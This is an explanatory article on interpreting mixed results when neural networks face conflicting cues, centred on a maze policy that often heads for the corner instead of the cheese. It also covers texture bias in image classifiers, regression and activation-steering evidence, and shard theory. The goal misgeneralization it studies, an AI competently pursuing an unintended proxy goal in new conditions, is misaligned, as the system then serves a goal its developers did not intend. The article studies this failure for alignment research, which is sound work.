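# Blended cues or separate goals: how to read mixed results in conflict tests of neural networks

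## Conflict tests and three readings of a mixed result

A conflict test is an experiment on a trained neural network in which cues that agreed during training point to different answers. A cue is a feature of the input that can guide a choice, such as the sight of cheese in a maze, the outline of an animal, or the texture of its skin. Researchers run these tests because a good score on the training task doesn't show which cues the network uses. If two cues always appeared together and agreed during training, the network may have learned to use either cue or some combination of them.

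Conflict tests often give mixed results. A network follows one cue on some inputs and the other on the rest, or gives each answer some probability. This can be read as a single goal pursued with some noise, a weighted blend of the two cues, or two separate habits, with something in the context determining which takes over. These readings imply different behaviour on untested inputs, but a single percentage for how often the network follows one cue can fit all three.

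### How training ties two cues together

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out moves and the training procedure strengthens those that led to reward. The result is a policy, a program that takes in a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each possible move. In every training maze the cheese was in the upper right corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the upper right corner" called for the same moves and earned the same reward. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and ran competently to the corner.

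A network shows goal misgeneralization when, after training that did not separate the intended goal from another, it competently pursues the other goal in new conditions. A mouse that got stuck against a wall would also have failed, but this would not count, because it would not be competently pursuing any goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a training maze as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (the corner) is also optimal for the true goal (the cheese). An optimal corner-seeking policy therefore loses no reward in such a maze. Adding a few distinguishing mazes may not prevent corner-seeking either. Suppose total reward in each maze ranges from 0 to 1, and training accepts any policy whose average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible. If at most 2 percent of the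 mazes distinguish the goals, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.02 on average, so training can accept it. This theorem shows that training can produce such a mouse, but whether it does depends on which cue is easier for the network to learn. In another game, tested by Langosco and colleagues, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and placing it randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

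Cues naturally occur together in photographs. An elephant in a photograph, for example, has both an elephant's outline and an elephant's skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another. They made 1,280 images that combine one picture's shape with another's texture, including a cat in elephant skin. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, assigned a probability of 63.9 percent to "Indian elephant" for the cat image. All four networks tested had recognized the source pictures, so an odd answer to the composite is hard to attribute to a failure to recognize the cat or the elephant skin separately.

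Networks can do well on the training task using mostly texture. Networks given only patches nine pixels wide had the right label among their first five guesses for 70 percent of the images in ImageNet, the labelled photographs these classifiers were trained on. The preference for texture came largely from the data. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, where texture no longer indicates the object, its share of shape answers rose from 22 to 81 percent.

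### What a mixed result looks like

The shape fraction is the number of shape-consistent answers divided by the number of answers consistent with either shape or texture. Human observers scored 95.9 percent. AlexNet, an older network, scored 42.9 percent, a mixed result with a near-even split between shape and texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) still call the cue-conflict test the de facto standard, but object that a ratio hides how strongly a network responds to either cue.

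*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied another of the maze policies that Langosco's group had trained, this one with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five block. It examined the policy's behavior at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge. The policy reached the cheese in roughly seven out of ten mazes with such a square. In others it bypassed the cheese and headed for the corner.

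When a network gives a mixed result, its behaviour may not determine which goal it has. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give an example from a small grid game in which the player collects apples, dodges monsters and can pick up shields for protection against them. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are nearly always present. Its training was therefore consistent with a range of goals, from "shields before apples, always" to "shields before apples while there are monsters". In episodes of 200 steps, once the monsters had gone, the agent's behaviour fell between these two goals. It collected too many shields and too few apples, but the imbalance was smaller than "shields before apples, always" would produce. Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with behaviour if the behaviour achieves that goal well, whether or not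 the network represents the goal internally, and they note that several goals may meet this standard at once.

### Probabilities and log-odds

Comparing the readings requires a common scale. The maze policy assigns a probability to each of five actions (up, down, left, right, stay). Suppose that at some decision square, "up" leads to the cheese and has probability 0.60, while "right" leads to the corner and has probability 0.20. The other three actions share the remaining 0.20. If we ignore those three, the odds are 3 to 1 in favor of the cheese path, which gives it a probability of 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

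The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, here log 3, or about 1.1. Zero means that the two paths are equally likely, and a negative number favours the corner. The logistic function, written σ, leads back from log-odds to a probability:

P(cheese) = σ(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L stands for the log-odds.

The logistic function, which converts log-odds to probabilities, is an S-shaped curve. Log-odds of 0 give a probability of 0.5, log-odds of 1.1 give 0.75, and log-odds of 2.2 give 0.90. Each increase of 1.1 triples the odds, but it changes the probability a lot in the middle of the scale and very little near the ends. Log-odds therefore suit models in which influences add up, because the total can keep growing without the probability exceeding 1.

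The maze network has no memory and its calculation is deterministic, so the same picture always yields the same probabilities. The only randomness comes when the program draws a move from those probabilities. A probability of 0.75 at a decision square is therefore a fixed output that any reading has to account for.

### The three formulas

On the one-goal reading, the policy values each path under one utility and usually takes the better one:

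P(cheese) = σ(β × [V(cheese path) − V(corner path)])

V is the value of a path and β is the policy's sensitivity to differences in value. The utility may well put some value on both places, but it is a single goal because the values it assigns stay the same from maze to maze. Mixed choices then come from paths with nearly equal values. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the general form of this rule the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that the choice is random when β is zero and approaches a deterministic choice of the best option as β grows without limit. Pitis also derives the rule from axioms, chiefly that the relative preference between two actions should not depend on what else is available. But the derivation needs at least three actions. With two, any rule that rises with the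 difference in value satisfies that axiom, so a choice between two paths gives no special support to the logistic shape.

The simplest one-goal account of the mouse is a policy that depends only on path distance and discounts cheese more the farther the mouse has to walk. The informal write-up *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* presents this account as the naive guess, then rejects it.

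The weighted-mixture reading drops the common currency and lets each cue push:

log-odds of cheese = w₁ × e₁ + w₂ × e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are the evidence strengths of the cheese and the corner, measured by how far each cue, presented alone, moves the log-odds on that input. Evidence for the corner counts as negative. When both cues are present, the policy multiplies their evidence by the cue weights w₁ and w₂, which stay the same across inputs. (Models of human perception derive weights from how noisy each cue is.) The rule is additive because each cue contributes its own term regardless of what the other cue indicates. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) uses the same form for models that take in both pictures and text, as when a passage describes a gray sky and the photograph shows a blue one. It adds a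 term for the model's bias toward an answer before any evidence is given.

The formula is easier to apply to sky colours than to mazes. With sky colours, an experimenter can withhold either the passage or the photograph and measure the effect of the other alone. In a maze, the experimenter can remove the cheese but not the top-right corner, so the effect of the cheese can't be measured alone.

On the context-switching reading there are two rules, one for cheese and one for the corner, and a gate:

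P(cheese) = g(x) × P₁(cheese) + (1 − g(x)) × P₂(cheese)

P₁ is what the cheese rule would do, P₂ is what the corner rule would do, and g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input x. In strict gating, the context selects which cue or goal controls the choice, so g is always 0 or 1. In machine learning, the formula describes a "mixture of experts", in which a gating function weights the output of each of several specialized models by its relevance to the input, as in *Simultaneous Feature and Expert Selection within Mixture of Experts* (2014). *Mixture of ELM based experts with trainable gating network* (2021) credits the idea to Jacobs and colleagues in 1991. Mini and colleagues favour a reading of this kind for the mouse, which they describe as pursuing "multiple, context-dependent goals".

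A gate at 0.5 is similar to a weighted mixture, but the gate averages the rules' probabilities, while the mixture adds up their log-odds. When both rules favor the same answer, the gate can never give that answer a higher probability than the more confident rule does, but the mixture can.

### One maze, worked three ways

Here is an invented maze. From the decision square the cheese is 4 steps away and the corner is 10.

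Suppose the one-goal policy has a utility of 10 for reaching the cheese and 9 for reaching the corner, minus 0.2 per step. The 4-step path to the cheese has a net utility of 10 − 0.8 = 9.2, and the 10-step path to the corner has a net utility of 9 − 2 = 7. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the difference of 2.2 gives log-odds of 1.1, so the policy takes the cheese path with probability 0.75.

Suppose instead that the network uses a weighted mixture, in which the sight of the cheese has a log-odds value of 2.0 and the corner has −1.5, with weights of 1 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1, which again gives a probability of 0.75.

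In the switching policy, the gate gives full control to the cheese rule whenever the cheese lies within four squares in a straight line, as it does here. The cheese rule takes the cheese path with probability 0.75, while the corner rule, when it has control, takes that path with probability 0.10. A softer gate with g = 0.75 would give the same 0.75 probability here if each rule always took its own path.

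So the observation "0.75 at this square" doesn't favour any of the three readings. The same ambiguity arises outside invented mazes. Barua and colleagues point out that a model that switches to its more confident source could behave the same as one that blends both. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) set text against images, and between 39 and 78 percent of the answers exactly copied the midpoint of an interval stated in the text. A fitted image weight of 0.3 there often meant that a model copied the text on most trials and read the image on the others.

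The three readings predict different responses when the maze changes. Suppose the experimenter adds walls so that the walk to the corner takes 20 steps, while the cheese and the corner stay where they are in the picture. For the one-goal policy, the value of the corner path drops to 5 and the log-odds rise to 2.1. The weighted mixture does not react if its evidence depends on where things appear in the picture, and the switching policy does not react either. Now suppose instead that the walls stay as they were and the cheese moves two steps farther away, just past the four-square limit. For the one-goal policy, the cheese path loses 0.4 in value. For the weighted mixture, assume that the evidence from the cheese falls from 2.0 to 1.8. The log-odds then fall to 0.9 under both of these policies, while the switching policy's gate flips.

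| Probability of the cheese path | Original maze | Longer walk to the corner | Cheese two steps farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Weighted mixture | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Context switching | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The mouse's average behavior is therefore not enough to predict what it will do in a new maze. If the weighted mixture is right, moving the cheese slightly changes the mouse's behavior slightly, but if there is a gate, the same move can make a mouse that mostly goes for the cheese mostly walk away from it.

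The invented numbers make the three readings look easier to tell apart than they are. Each formula stands for a family of policies, and the families overlap. The one-goal log-odds above are a sum of a cheese term and a corner term, so the algebra alone does not separate that policy from a weighted mixture. The two differ in which terms the sum may include and how those terms may be weighted. Under this utility, each step lowers the value by the same amount on either path, so adding four steps to both would leave the log-odds unchanged, whereas a weighted mixture can weight the two distances differently. A mixture whose evidence tracked walking distance would also have reacted to the new walls, and a gate that opened gradually would have shown no sudden drop. An experimenter therefore has to specify what the value, the evidence or the gate depends on before a test can rule out any of the three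 readings.

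## The context-switching view: a maze policy whose goal depends on the maze

To test a context-switching account, an experimenter must first specify which features of the context determine the goal the network pursues. For the maze policy, Mini and colleagues point to the cheese's distance from the top-right corner and its distance from the mouse. Their evidence comes from statistics on several thousand runs and from edits to signals inside the network.

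### The network and its training

The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter, so a piece of cheese produces a similar response wherever it appears. The input is a 64-by-64-pixel color image of the whole maze, so distant cheese is as visible as cheese next to the mouse.

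Langosco's group trained this network on 100,000 randomly generated mazes for 200 million time steps. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the run. The group trained fifteen networks this way, varying where the cheese could be. It was always in the top-right square for the first network, anywhere in the top-right two-by-two block for the second, and so on up to fifteen by fifteen. The mazes filled at most a 25-by-25 grid. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the fifth network, trained with cheese in the top-right five-by-five block.

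The cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five block, so a mouse that walked to the corner would often reach the block but miss the cheese. The fifth network therefore needed some response to the cheese itself. It did not learn to head for the cheese from anywhere in the maze, though that would have earned the full reward. A tendency to go up and to the right, combined with an attraction to nearby cheese, would have been enough to succeed in training.

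### Predicting the choice from three distances

The researchers drew 10,000 random mazes in which the cheese could be anywhere, and ran the policy once in each. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese inside the top-right five-by-five block, where conditions match training. That left 5,239 runs. Someone who always guessed that the mouse would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4 percent of the time.

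To improve on that guess, the researchers measured distances between five pairs of landmarks, such as the cheese and the corner, or the cheese and the decision square. They measured each distance both in a straight line and in steps along the maze's paths. One further measure of the cheese's position brought the total to eleven features. Six of these beat the 71.4 percent baseline when used alone, and all six are distances from the cheese. The best, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the five-by-five block, gave 77.5 percent. Neither distance from the decision square to the corner did better than always guessing "cheese".

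Different measures of distance in a maze are correlated. Cheese that is far away in a straight line is usually far away on foot as well, and a regression can divide the weight between two such features almost arbitrarily, or even give one of them the wrong sign. The researchers therefore fitted the six useful features together on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept only the three whose coefficients never changed sign. A logistic regression on these three predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy on held-out mazes, compared with 84.1 percent for all six.

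| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square | −1.405 |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | −0.577 |
| Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | −0.516 |
| Intercept | 1.355 |

The regression multiplies each distance by its coefficient and adds the results to the intercept to get the log-odds that the mouse reaches the cheese. Since all three coefficients are negative, the mouse is less likely to reach cheese that is farther from the corner or from the decision square.

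Turning the coefficients into probabilities requires knowing the unit of distance, which can be inferred from the numbers. The unit can't be maze squares, because cheese five squares from the corner would then have log-odds below −5, and the mouse would almost never reach it. A scale from 0 to 1 doesn't work either, because the log-odds could then never exceed 1.355, a probability of 0.79. A model that never assigns any outcome a probability above 0.79 could hardly be right 82.4 percent of the time.

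The coefficients do make sense if the distances are standardized, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The log-odds across mazes then have a mean of 1.355 and a standard deviation of about 1.8, given the 0.886 correlation between the two distances to the cheese. If the log-odds roughly follow a bell curve, the equation implies that the mouse reaches the cheese in about 71 percent of mazes, as the researchers observed.

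On that scale, the fitted equation gives these probabilities:

| Change from the average maze | Log-odds | Probability of reaching the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese one standard deviation nearer the corner | 2.76 | 0.94 |
| No change | 1.355 | 0.79 |
| Cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner | −0.05 | 0.49 |
| Cheese two standard deviations farther from the corner | −1.455 | 0.19 |
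| One standard deviation more steps to the cheese | 0.778 | 0.69 |

Moving the cheese one standard deviation away from the corner, with its distance from the decision square unchanged, turns a mouse that usually gets the cheese into one that gets it about half the time. The same change in the number of steps to the cheese costs only about ten percentage points. Accuracy falls to 75.9 percent without the distance from cheese to corner, but stays above 81 percent without either one of the other two. (The probability for the average maze, 0.79, is higher than the overall rate of 71.4 percent because the logistic curve flattens near the top. Badly placed cheese lowers the probability by more than well-placed cheese raises it.)

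Mini and colleagues warn against reading much into the size of the coefficients and put more trust in their signs. In a smaller regression that they ran on the same network, with about 550 mazes, the coefficient was −0.348 for steps to the cheese and −0.745 for straight-line distance to it, so the order of the two had reversed. The probabilities in the table are therefore best read as a description of one fitted equation. The exact figures might change with a new sample, but the large effect of the corner distance would probably remain, since it was the largest in both regressions.

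The regression also predicts a coarser outcome than the choice at the decision square. Each maze contributes one run, with moves sampled from the policy's probabilities. If the mouse has a 0.75 probability of reaching the cheese in some maze, even the best prediction for a single run there will be wrong one time in four, so 100 percent accuracy was never attainable. A longer path to the cheese also gives the mouse more chances to make a stray move. This can't fully explain why the number of steps matters, because the researchers also compared two mazes with the same straight-line distances but different numbers of steps to the cheese, and the policy's probabilities favored moving away from the cheese in the maze with the longer path. In some mazes, the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the corner.

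Mini and colleagues infer from the regression's success that the network's goal is context-dependent "rather than chosen at random". The regression does rule out a mouse that chooses with the same probabilities in every maze. But the choice could be predictable without any switch between goals, because distance can also affect it under the one-goal and weighted-mixture readings.

The pattern extends beyond the fifth network. The researchers repeated the regression on the thirteen networks whose training block was at least three by three, leaving out two with smaller blocks that did not pursue cheese outside the top-right five-by-five block. In all thirteen, cheese was less likely to attract the mouse the farther it was from the corner and the more steps away it was. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was less consistent: negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive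 in one. The largest training block, fifteen by fifteen, completely covers many smaller mazes, yet the network trained on it had a coefficient of −1.726 for the distance from cheese to corner.

### The shard account

Alexander Turner and Peli Grietzer, who co-wrote the paper, interpret this pattern with shard theory, a hypothesis about how reinforcement learning forms goals. A shard is a part of a network that pushes behavior toward some outcome and is more active in some situations than in others. When a run ends in reward, training strengthens the computations that contributed to its moves, in the situations where they contributed. On this view, training produces a collection of shards, each with its own triggers, and the network need not have a single fixed ranking of outcomes. Turner and Grietzer compare the network's decisions to the votes of a coalition in which each member's voting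 power depends on the context.

For the mouse, reward could favor moving toward the cheese over moving toward the corner only where the paths to the two had parted. In the training mazes, that almost always happened inside the top-right block, where the cheese was close to the corner and a few squares from the mouse. On the long walk up to the block, the same moves led toward both. Training therefore strengthened distinctly cheese-directed moves when the cheese was near both the mouse and the corner.

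These properties can hold to different degrees in a test maze, and the shard account predicts that the cheese shard's influence varies with them. In one of the researchers' mazes, the mouse makes a four-square detour to pick up cheese on the right-hand side. In another, it passes up cheese only two squares from its starting point in the bottom-left corner. Detour length alone can't explain this, because the mouse skips the shorter detour. On the shard account, the second piece of cheese has less influence because it is in a part of the maze where training never rewarded the mouse for going after cheese.

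The shard account's greatest success is explaining why the distance between the cheese and the corner affects the mouse's choice. This distance has the largest coefficient in the regression, though it is not obvious why it should matter once the distance between the mouse and the cheese is taken into account. The account attributes the effect to the history of training.

The policy's moves also vary within a maze. Mini and colleagues mapped its move probabilities with the mouse placed at each open square of a maze. In the maze they show, the likely moves lead to the cheese from nearby squares and follow a path toward the top right from elsewhere. Turner and Grietzer suspect that the mouse's priorities change as it walks. However, a single goal with a discount for distance could produce a similar map, since cheese would be worth more when it was closer.

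Turner and Grietzer's account is built on switching, but they expect behavior to change gradually. They think a shard becomes active roughly to the degree that a new maze resembles the training mazes. They also suspect that the network learns several versions of a condition at once, so "the cheese is close" might mean close in a straight line, close on foot, or some of both. Combining several gradual measures seldom produces a sharp cutoff. The network also had no reason to learn to ignore cheese beyond a particular distance, because no training maze had cheese outside the block. From videos of the runs and from the regressions, Turner and Grietzer judged that distance changes the odds smoothly, though they describe their statistical procedure as non-rigorous and the shard interpretation as underdeveloped.

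They did not give the account a formula. One way to write it down is:

log-odds of cheese = a₁(x) × s₁ − a₂(x) × s₂

Here s₁ is the push that the cheese shard gives when fully active, s₂ is the same for the corner shard, and a₁(x) and a₂(x) are numbers between 0 and 1 for how active each shard is in maze x. Suppose that s₁ is 4, s₂ is 2, and the corner shard's activity is always 0.7. If the cheese is near both the mouse and the corner, the cheese shard's activity might be 0.9, which gives log-odds of 3.6 − 1.4 = 2.2 and a probability of 0.90. If the cheese is in the middle of the maze, the cheese shard's activity might be 0.6, and the probability falls to 0.73. If the cheese is in the bottom left, the activity might be 0.3, and the probability falls to 0.45. Both shards affect the probability in all three cases, so neither has complete control.

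Written this way, the shard account is a soft form of context switching, in which the context turns each influence up or down. It differs from a weighted mixture with fixed weights only if the context changes a cue's influence beyond what the cue's own strength explains. For example, the same cheese in the same place would have to count for less in a maze where the corner is easy to reach. If the cheese shard's activity depends only on where the cheese is and how far away it is, then a₁(x) × s₁ is the strength of the cheese's evidence in that maze. If the corner shard's activity also depends only on the corner, the formula is a weighted mixture with fixed weights.

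### Signals for the cheese inside the network

The statistics describe only what the mouse does. Mini and colleagues also looked for the cheese goal inside the network, about halfway through its calculation. By then the network has turned the picture of the maze into 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Each channel is 16 by 16, which gives 32,768 numbers, or activations, in total. The researchers checked the channels one at a time and found eleven in which high activations appear where the cheese is and move when it moves. Their clearest example is channel 55.

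A channel can track the cheese without affecting the mouse's choice, so the researchers tested the eleven channels by resampling. While running the network on one maze, they replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a run on a different maze, the donor. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, a donor maze with cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, even if its walls are different. If the donor's cheese is elsewhere, the mouse should behave as though its own cheese had moved there.

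Across 200 mazes, donors with cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for donors with cheese in the same place. This gap is strong evidence that the channels affect the choice through the cheese's position. The 11 percent shows that they also carry other information that affects the choice, though more weakly.

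A second measurement gives less clear results. In 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in the policy's action probabilities over every open square, and did the same for eleven other channels picked at random.

| Average change in action probabilities | Donor cheese in the same place | Donor cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

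As expected, the position of the donor's cheese matters when resampling the cheese-tracking channels and makes little difference for the others. But even when the cheese is in the same place, resampling the cheese-tracking channels changes the policy more than resampling random ones. Mini and colleagues concede that this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. They suggest that they may have picked channels with large effects in general, and that averaging over all squares can hide big changes at a few important ones. The second explanation is plausible because most squares in a maze are corridors, where the mouse has little to decide.

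In one experiment, the researchers changed a single activation in channel 55, at the grid position corresponding to a chosen place in the maze. They set it to +5.5, roughly nine times the value that the cheese normally produces in that channel. The mouse often walked to the chosen place and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route from the start to the top-right corner. When the place was far from that route, the mouse often went to the corner anyway, much as it does with real cheese.

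To measure this control, the researchers used a normalized path probability. They multiplied the probabilities of the moves on the direct route to a target square and took the n-th root, where n is the number of moves. For a route of four moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.324 and its fourth root is about 0.75. This gives a kind of average probability per move, so a long route isn't penalized for its length.

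Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 13-by-13 mazes and tried to steer the mouse to each open square in turn. The average probability of each move along the route to the target was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. On a ten-move route, the mouse would therefore walk straight to the target about 1.3 percent of the time with the first edit and 2.6 percent with the second. Both edits made the mouse more likely to reach the target, however far the target was from the route to the corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so they conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find.

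In another set of experiments, they computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations as the mouse moved through the maze largely stopped cheese-seeking. Over 100 mazes, the group found that the median probability of moving toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the vector did not similarly increase cheese-seeking. They built a "top-right vector" in a similar way, using a maze altered so that its paths reach higher into the corner. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make that less likely.

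### Would a blend respond to the same edits?

These experiments show that the network has a signal for the cheese's position and that the signal affects the mouse's moves. They don't show that the maze switches the network between goals, because a network that blends its cues would need the same signal.

In the invented maze used earlier to compare the three readings, the cheese adds 2.0 to the log-odds of the cheese path and the corner subtracts 0.9. Suppose an edit like channel 55's makes the cheese appear in a worse place, where it adds only 0.5. Under the weighted mixture, the log-odds fall to −0.4 and the probability of the cheese path drops from 0.75 to 0.40. Under the switching policy, the cheese now appears to be outside the four-square limit, so the corner rule takes over and the probability drops to 0.10. The most likely action changes from the cheese path to the corner path under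 both policies, so a count of such changes, like the 40 percent in the resampling experiment, can't distinguish them. Subtracting the cheese vector doesn't distinguish them either. It removes the cheese's contribution, which leaves the probability of the cheese path at 0.29 under the mixture and 0.10 under the switch, so the mouse usually heads for the corner in both cases.

A one-goal policy would also pass these tests. Whatever value it puts on cheese, it has to locate the cheese before it can choose a path. Channel 55 might therefore carry a belief about the maze rather than a motive, as readers pointed out when the group first published its results. The researchers replied that by "motivation" they mean whatever part of the calculation draws the mouse toward the target, and that changing where the cheese appears to be is one way to redirect it. That definition is workable, but finding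 a motivation for cheese under it doesn't show whether the network has a separate motivation for the corner or how the two combine.

The uneven effect of the cheese vector may come from how the network detects cheese, before the cheese and the corner compete, so it doesn't necessarily count against the additive rule. Subtracting the vector seems to hide the cheese. In several mazes it produced almost the same behavior as removing the cheese from the picture, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If cheese simply adds to the log-odds, doubling the signal should increase cheese-seeking. It didn't, perhaps because the network already detected the cheese clearly and a stronger signal had nothing to add.

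Mini and colleagues also combined their two edits, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at once. In the maze they show, the mouse ignored the cheese and went all the way to the corner. They were surprised that the edits didn't interfere with each other. An additive rule predicts independent effects, but both edits push the mouse in the same direction, and a switching policy with the cheese hidden would also go to the corner.

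A more demanding version of this experiment would measure the log-odds at the decision square in four conditions: no edit, the cheese edit alone, the corner edit alone, and both. Suppose the cheese edit alone lowers the log-odds from 1.1 to −0.4, a drop of 1.5, and the corner edit alone lowers them from 1.1 to 0.1. Under an additive rule, adding the cheese edit to the corner edit should still cause a drop of 1.5, to −1.4. If a strong corner signal instead makes the network switch to a corner rule, adding the cheese edit should make little or no difference. The results would still need careful interpretation, because an edited activation passes through several more layers before it affects a move, and those layers can distort the combined effect of two edits even if the choice rule is additive.

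*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up on the same network, looked at the last convolutional layer and found many channels that act as instructions to go up, right, down or left. When the cheese is in the top-right five-by-five block, following these channels leads to it. When the cheese is elsewhere, they often lead to the corner instead. So in many mazes the conflict between cheese and corner is already settled by the last convolutional layer. Either a gate earlier in the network or a sum of the two influences could have settled it, since a sum also leaves a single preferred direction. Halfway through the network, some channels still mark the cheese, even in mazes where the mouse will ignore it, so most of the computation that settles the conflict against the cheese in those mazes probably happens between that point and the last convolutional layer.

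### How far the maze results reach

The 2023 paper studies a small network that does one simple task. Within those limits, the behavior seems robust. Besides the regressions on thirteen networks, one of the researchers trained new networks with the same design and saw similar behavior.

The researchers and a critic disagreed from the start about whether the mixed behavior would survive a different kind of training. In online discussion of the results, the critic predicted that a more capable learning method would produce a mouse that finds the cheese in over 90 percent of test mazes, and that the mixed behavior would mostly disappear if the training mazes had cheese in a second region, such as the bottom right. The researchers expected the behavior to survive many slight changes in training, but they agreed that scattering the cheese throughout the maze might well produce something closer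 to a general cheese-seeker.

That last experiment would show how much the mouse's behavior depends on the narrow placement of the cheese in training. It wouldn't settle which reading is right, because all three predict that the mouse would go to the cheese more often. On the shard account, rewarding the mouse for reaching cheese all over the maze would give the cheese shard broader triggers. On the one-goal reading, it would teach the mouse to value cheese wherever it is, and in a weighted mixture, it would make the cheese a stronger cue.

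## The one-goal view: a single preference with noise, discounting or an unexpected feature

A mouse that goes to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in the next may have the same preference in both mazes. Its choices will vary if distance matters to it and it sometimes takes the worse path. They can also look mixed if it follows a feature of the picture that the experimenter didn't think to test.

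### Graded choice from fixed values

Discounting means that a reward counts for less the longer it takes to reach. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward 10 steps away keeps 0.95^10 of its value, or about 60 percent. Suppose that the cheese and the corner are each worth 1 and that the policy's sensitivity to differences in value is 5. Then

P(cheese) = σ(5 × [0.95^c − 0.95^k])

where c is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and k is the number of steps to the corner. With the corner 20 steps away, the formula gives:

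| Steps to the cheese | Value of the cheese path | Value of the corner path | Log-odds | Probability of the cheese path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.36 | −0.72 | 0.33 |

The utility is the same in all three rows. Discounting makes the mouse favor the nearer place, but because its sensitivity is limited, it still sometimes chooses the farther one. With a sensitivity of 50, the mouse would nearly always go for cheese 10 steps away and almost never for cheese 30 steps away.

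Discounting also weakens a preference when both places are far away. If both walks in the first row grow by 40 steps, the probability of the cheese path falls from 0.77 to 0.54, because neither reward is worth much at that distance. This helps the one-goal view explain why the network got the cheese in nearly every training maze. Equal values for the cheese and the corner can't explain it, since they give the cheese path a probability of only 0.39 when the cheese is 4 steps away and the corner 2. If the cheese is worth 2 and the corner 1, that probability rises to 0.97, but the same utility gives only 0.59 when the cheese is 30 steps away and the corner 20. A single fixed utility can therefore produce almost perfect results in the training region and mixed results outside it.

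It does badly on one of the researchers' examples, a maze in which the mouse starts in the bottom left and passes up cheese two squares away. If the corner is 40 steps away, even the equal-value policy would take that cheese 98 percent of the time. The researchers chose this maze to illustrate a point, though, so the statistics from thousands of mazes deserve more weight.

### What discounting rules out

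Discounting depends on the number of steps to a goal, so a policy with fixed values should make the same choice in two mazes with the same walking distances, even if the path to the cheese is straight in one and folded back on itself in the other. Mini and colleagues note that an optimal policy would generally depend only on distance in steps. If straight-line distance affects the choice when the number of steps is held constant, that is evidence against the discounting account. Turner and Grietzer argue that such effects seem to rule out simple discounted utilities.

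Their regression includes such an effect. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is nearly as large as the one for the number of steps. But the two distances are strongly correlated (0.886).

The variance inflation factor measures how much such an overlap adds to the uncertainty of a coefficient. It equals 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a variable's variation that the other variables in the regression predict. A correlation of 0.886 gives an R² of 0.785 and a factor of about 4.65. Turner and Grietzer got 4.66 for the straight-line distance and 4.64 for the steps, so nearly all the overlap is between these two variables. They treat a factor above 4 as a warning sign. The square root of 4.66 is about 2.2, so each coefficient is roughly twice as uncertain as it would be if the distances were unrelated.

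Dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese lowers the regression's accuracy from 82.4 to 81.7 percent, a difference of about 37 mazes in 5,239. When Turner and Grietzer repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping it did not lower accuracy, which surprised them because their other qualitative results had held in the second batch. They also tried editing mazes by hand to change only this distance, but such edits are hard to make and the results were mixed. The coefficient did keep its sign in regressions on 200 random subsets of the variables, which supports the effect. They suspect the effect would show more clearly in the network's action probabilities than in a count of how often it reaches the cheese.

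They say their belief in the effect is weak, and Turner would no longer make it a headline result. But the main text of the 2023 paper concludes that visual closeness to the cheese activates the pursuit of it, a stronger claim than the second batch supports.

Even a confirmed effect might be consistent with the one-goal view. A network that looks at a small picture may estimate walking distance badly, and straight-line distance, which has a correlation of 0.886 with it, is a useful substitute. The mouse would then have a single discounted goal and an inaccurate estimate of how long the walk is.

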